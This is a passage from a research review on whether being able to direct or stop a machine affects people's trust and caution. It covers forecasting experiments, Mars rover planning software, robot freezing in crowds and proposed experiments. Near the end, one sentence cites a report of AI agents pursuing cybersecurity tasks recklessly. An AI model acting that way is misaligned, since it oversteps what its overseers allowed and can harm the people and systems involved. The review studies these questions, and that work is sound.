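Researchers also need to distinguish having control from using it. People who distrust a machine may press a stop button more often, so comparing those who press it with those who don't could make the button appear to cause distrust. A safer method is to compare everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, as Kroon did, and to record button presses separately.

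To test calibration, an experimenter could give some people a reliable machine and others an unreliable one, and let only some people in each group direct it. If direction helps people calibrate their trust, those with control should be better at telling whether their machine is reliable.

| Study | Design | Sample | Type of direction | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Each person played all four versions | 12 | Commands, suggestions, warnings or no messages | Trust questionnaire; visits to the tiger's room | Higher trust with commands and suggestions; no significant difference in visits |
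| Delft experiment with roles reversed | Two groups | 40 | Orders or tips from the agent to the person | Trustworthiness of the person | No significant overall difference |
| Kroon | Two groups, measured three times | 30 | Agent gives up some authority after a breach | Trust questionnaire | No significant difference between the groups |
| He and colleagues | Four groups | 248 | Editing plans, stepping in during execution, both or neither | Trust, calibration and task results | No significant effect on trust ratings; no overall gain in calibration; mixed task results |
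| Dietvorst and colleagues, first two experiments | Four groups in each | 288 and 816 | Limited or free adjustment of forecasts, or none | Choice of the model; confidence in it | Far more people chose a model they could adjust; no notable difference in confidence |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, third experiment | Three methods, then a free choice | 818 | Limited or free adjustment, or none | Satisfaction, beliefs about the model and later choice | All more favourable to the algorithm after adjustment |
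| Anthropic | Usage records, with no comparison group | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Approvals and interruptions | How often users did each | With experience, less manual approval and more interruptions |

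## Overly conservative behaviour when a teammate cannot be directed

If a stop button makes people more willing to use a machine, removing the button should make them more cautious. The further claim that they become too cautious rests largely on a single sentence.

### Tracing the claim

Dinu's bachelor's thesis, *Assessing the Changes in Human Trustworthiness* (2022), reports the Delft experiment in which RescueBot gave people orders or tips. In the background section, Dinu writes that a lack of directability frequently increases mistrust and "leads to overly conservative behavior", citing page 24 of *No AI Is an Island*.

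Johnson and Vera write that being able to limit or quickly change a teammate's actions increases confidence in how the team will behave. They add that "lack of such controls often leads to mistrust and overly conservative behavior". They cite no study and give no data for this, and they don't say who becomes conservative or in what kind of work. The surrounding paragraph is about how people calibrate their trust in technology, so they probably mean the people who work with the machine.

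Their sentence is narrower than Dinu's version because it covers only ways to limit a teammate or change its course quickly, not hints or warnings. In Dinu's experiment the machine directed the person, so the experiment did not test the claim either.

The phrase "overly conservative behavior" could describe three things. People may keep a job that the machine could do, or take it back too early. Designers may forbid a machine from doing useful things because nobody could correct it once it is running. Or the machine may act too cautiously because its software assumes that it cannot influence anyone around it.

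### People who keep the work for themselves

Johnson and Vera's article describes one case of people resisting a machine they could not adjust, though they don't connect it to the sentence about conservatism. In 2002, NASA's Ames Research Center introduced planning software for the Mars Exploration Rovers. A mission engineer entered the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a "Plan All" button. The software then planned as much science as the rover's resources allowed. But it moved everything around, and the engineers found the new plan extremely hard to change or check. They called the software "the blender", and the mission almost dropped it before the rovers landed.

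The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction added one, but concluded after watching the engineers work that it was the wrong solution. The specialists and the AI team then developed an algorithm that improved the plan while changing the engineers' arrangement as little as possible. With it, the engineers could produce plans much faster than expected, and later missions adopted the software.

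The engineers may not have been too cautious. The software could not represent every constraint as the scientists intended, so the engineers had good reason to want to change its plans. The plans were also hard to check, which is a problem of observability. Johnson and Vera give no figures for how often the engineers rejected a plan or how much they trusted the software.

The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide better measurements of people under-using a machine because they can't adjust it. People who had to accept a statistical model's forecasts unchanged were much less likely to use the model, and their predictions were less accurate on average as a result. They were paid for accuracy, so their caution cost them money.

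Johnson and Vera's sentence pairs mistrust with conservatism, but these people held back without reporting less confidence in the model.

Keeping a job for oneself isn't always safe, either. In Jiang and colleagues' game, players who were too cautious to send the agent into the tiger's room might have to go in themselves and risk being bitten.

### When caution is justified

In the earlier worked example, a machine without controls was worth using only if it succeeded more than about 89% of the time. A person is therefore right to refuse one that succeeds 80% of the time but wrong to refuse one that succeeds 95% of the time. The 95% machine yields 6.5 on average and doing the job by hand yields 2, so each refusal loses 4.5 on average.

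But people rarely know a machine's true success rate. A machine that succeeds 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Someone who has seen only ten successes might reasonably hesitate, even if the machine is 95% reliable and the real risk doesn't justify that much caution.

People may also take over from an automated system earlier than they need to. Johnson and Vera give figures for self-driving cars tested in California with safety drivers ready to take control. In 2017, the best company averaged 5,128 miles between takeovers of any kind but about 50,000 miles between takeovers that prevented an accident, so only about one takeover in ten was strictly necessary.

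Taking over ten times to prevent one crash is worthwhile if a crash is more than ten times as bad as a needless takeover, so that ratio does not mean the drivers were too cautious. The companies had also told them to avoid risk. These drivers had full control of the car, so a lack of control could not have caused their caution.

People might still take over early for lack of control when the only control they have is crude. Suppose an automated car follows the vehicle in front too closely for its driver's comfort. A driver who can ask for a larger gap, as Johnson and Vera note that Tesla's drivers could, may leave the system on, but one who can only switch it off may do so long before there is any danger.

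### Designers who restrict a machine

A machine can also seem overly cautious because its designers have limited what it may do. Some of these limits make sense when nobody can step in. For example, a hospital might restrict a delivery robot to empty corridors at night if no staff could stop it during the day.

Restrictions like this are common in practice, but it is hard to know how much they are due to a lack of directability. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, note that warehouses do not let people and robots move freely in the same areas, because of concerns about safety and efficiency. A stop button might ease some of the safety concerns, but it would do little to keep robots and people out of each other's way.

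Control over a robot can let its designers allow it to do more. For a test among holiday visitors to a science museum who did not know about the experiment, *HiCrowd* (2026) put a touch sensor in the robot's handle. The robot drove itself only while a supervisor held the handle, so the supervisor could stop it immediately by letting go. The paper does not report what the robot would have been allowed to do without the handle, so the case illustrates the idea but does not measure the effect.

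### Why a robot freezes in a crowd

A robot can also be overcautious because of how its software models people. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot problem", in which the robot's planner classifies every path as unsafe once a crowd becomes complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary detours, even though a usable path often exists.

The robot observes the people around it and predicts where each of them will walk. These predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. Suppose the robot could be wrong about a person's sideways speed by 0.3 metres per second in either direction. Four seconds ahead, that person could be anywhere in a strip 2.4 metres wide. Two such strips side by side would nearly fill a five-metre corridor.

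The planner then compares possible routes, adding a penalty for any that might lead to a collision. When the strips cover all the space ahead, every forward route carries a large penalty, so standing still or creeping along a wall scores best. The robot observes and plans again, but if the crowd stays dense, the result is the same.

Better predictions seem the obvious remedy, and much earlier research had tried to provide them. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that they cannot solve the problem in general. The planner chooses the route with the lowest expected cost:

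*J*(*r*) = the average of *c*(*r*, *h*) over the paths *h* that people might take

Here *r* is the robot's route, and *c* is its cost, including any collisions. With perfect prediction, only one set of human paths, *h*, remains, so the average is just *c*(*r*, *h*). But the planner still treats *h* as fixed whatever the robot does. As more people enter the same area, their paths fill it, and the cost of even the best route goes up. If three people are walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of their present course shows no gap.

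People get through crowds by making room for one another. A planner that leaves this out assumes that people will not make room for the robot.

The opposite assumption, that everyone will give way, is also unsafe. Trautman warns that it would produce an overaggressive robot. He proposed a model that predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each of them, then reduces the probability of any combination in which two come too close. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by

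1 − *α* exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

In this formula, *d* is the distance between the two, *h* now sets the safety margin, and *α* sets how strongly they avoid each other. Trautman used values of *α* between 0.9 and 0.99. If *α* is 0.99, a future in which two walkers occupy the same spot becomes 100 times less likely, while one in which they stay well apart is almost unaffected. The most likely combination of paths is often one in which everybody changes course slightly. The robot uses its own path from that combination as its plan.

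The model also handles someone who refuses to move. As the robot gets closer, its observations of that person begin to outweigh its expectation that they will make room, and the robot goes round them.

The freezing problem concerns mutual influence between the robot and the people it meets, not whether a human operator can command the robot. An operator might be able to drive a frozen robot forward with a joystick, but its planner would still predict that nobody will step aside. Influencing pedestrians is a form of directability under the broad 2014 definition, but Johnson and Vera's sentence describes a different relationship. The robot may already have the influence it needs, since people would make room for it, but its planner does not account for this.

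### What happened in a real crowd

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested these ideas in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot had to cross six metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The team completed 488 runs over about three months, with the robot controlled either by one of four planners or remotely by a person.

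A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. An operator then stopped the robot.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Models cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Models cooperation and several possible destinations | 108 | 19% |

The planner that ignored cooperation was both too cautious and less safe. Because it could not find a way through the crowd, it tended to make the robot creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid collisions. Above 0.8 people per square metre, when the crowd was almost shoulder to shoulder, all three planners usually failed.

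A fourth planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed down when someone was in the way. It was always safe, but it stopped completely when the density rose above 0.55 people per square metre. It could not steer round anyone, so its freezing shows the limits of a very simple design as well as the effect of ignoring cooperation. Trautman and colleagues also noticed that people could not tell whether a stationary robot was switched off or waiting for them.

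The large number of runs and the real lunchtime crowd make this unusually good evidence. But the operator had to walk within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved, and also had to judge when to stop a run. Both problems applied to all the planners, so they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 63% and 19%.

### Robot navigation in 2026

Robots can now cross some crowded places without freezing. *HiCrowd* reports that the robot with the touch-sensitive handle crossed the science museum floor 20 times, often passing about ten people, without colliding or freezing. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) describes runs in an outdoor gym, a subway station and a shopping mall, including one of 109 metres. People in the gym often blocked the robot, and it turned aside to let them pass. The robots'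 own developers ran these demonstrations, which are too few to show how often the robots would fail in regular use.

The freezing problem persists. *TASC* (2026) attributes freezing in dense crowds to planners that do not model how people make room. Assuming cooperation is not enough to prevent it, however. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) found that Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, a widely used method that assumes others will share the work of avoiding a collision, stayed safe but often froze. In a dense crowd, this method may still find no speed and direction that satisfies all its safety constraints.

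A robot that learns by trial and error can also become too cautious if its training punishes collisions heavily. Zhang and colleagues reduced the penalty for being near people as the crowd became denser. In simulations with up to 21 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m square, their robot reached its goal in more than 99% of episodes. But in random crowds, only 86% of episodes succeeded without a collision, so some of the progress came with a risk that would be unacceptable among real people.

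Researchers also disagree about how much cooperation a robot should expect. Stratton and colleagues had 80 people in the United States and France build block towers in pairs while a robot moved among them. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which predicted human movement differently. One version ignored people and another expected them to cooperate. The version that expected cooperation did no better than simpler ones, and people often did not return the robot's cooperation. When the robot moved more efficiently, people were often less comfortable and made less progress.

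This does not necessarily contradict the cafeteria results. The tower builders were busy and had little room, so stepping aside may have inconvenienced them more than it did someone queuing for pizza. A robot may need to learn when people are willing to make room as well as how they do it.

A robot cannot learn this in simulation if the simulated people never react to it. In the benchmark used by *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), 20 simulated people avoid one another but ignore the robot. This stops a robot from scoring well by forcing its way through, but it also makes the assumption behind the freezing problem true in the simulation. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of commercial cleaning robots in an airport, reports that most research on this kind of navigation still takes place in simulations and laboratories.

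### People who acted more with an AI teammate

Some evidence suggests, in contrast, that people do more when paired with an AI. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, had teams of three steer a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member steered left and right, another steered up and down, and the third controlled the speed. In ten teams, all three were ordinary participants. In twelve others, the third member was "Alice", supposedly an advanced AI but actually an expert experimenter with a disguised voice.

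Participants working with Alice pressed their controls significantly more often than those in all-human teams, although Alice acted about as often as a human in the same role. Their teams also passed through fewer rings. Trust in Alice rose over three sessions, but the performance gap remained. Qin and colleagues suggest that people were trying to make up for weaknesses they saw in their supposed AI teammate.

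The experiment varied what team members could say to one another, though it did not test directability itself. In some trials they had to stay silent, in others they could use set commands such as "faster", and in others they could speak freely. Participants working with Alice pressed their controls more under all three rules, so being able to speak to her did not remove the difference.

Qin and colleagues counted a long press as one action, so more presses do not always mean bolder steering. A nervous participant who made five small taps would record more actions than a confident one who held the control down once. The extra activity could therefore be a sign of caution. It at least shows that people who are uneasy about a teammate don't always do less.

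AI agents can also be too incautious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described agents that pursued their tasks recklessly. It did not compare agents that people could direct with agents they could not, so it does not test this section's claim.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test whether a lack of control over a robot makes people too cautious by varying their control while keeping the robot's reliability the same. Participants would watch the robot do sample jobs and learn its true success rate. For each new job, they would choose whether to do it themselves or hand it to the robot. Half would work with a robot that succeeds 80% of the time and half with one that succeeds 95% of the time. The experimenter would divide each half into three groups.

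| Group | What happens when the robot fails | Success rate at which the robot is worth using |
|---|---|---|
| No control | The person takes the full loss | 89% |
| Insurance | The software cancels the loss in three quarters of failures, for a small fee | 72% |
| Control | The person can press a stop button, which works in three quarters of failures, for the same small cost | 72% |

These thresholds use the payoffs from the earlier example. The insured group and the group with the button face the same risks, provided that people press the button whenever the robot starts to fail. If only risk matters, the two groups should use the robot equally often. If the insured group uses the 95% robot less, its members are giving up money because they lack control, not because of the risk. With about 90 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise from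 50% to 70% in the share of people who hand over a job. The experimenter should also measure trust separately, since the forecasting experiments found that people can hold back without reporting less trust.

A study of designers would need different participants, such as engineers, who could each set a speed limit and a list of permitted actions for a robot with a known failure rate. Some engineers would be told that an operator can stop the robot, and the others that nobody can. If the second group set tighter limits, the experimenter could check whether they were overly conservative by comparing them with the limits that best balance useful work against harm.

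To test the robot itself, the experimenter could run the same planner in a simulated crowd, changing only whether the planner expects people to respond to the robot. The simulated people would make room in half the runs and ignore the robot in the other half. Freezing would count as excessive when people would have made room but the planner did not expect it. Runs in which the planner wrongly expected people to make room would show how often an overconfident robot causes collisions. In some runs, an operator would have a stop button but not be allowed to press it, to check that the freezing comes from the planner's assumptions about the crowd and not from whether anyone can command the robot.
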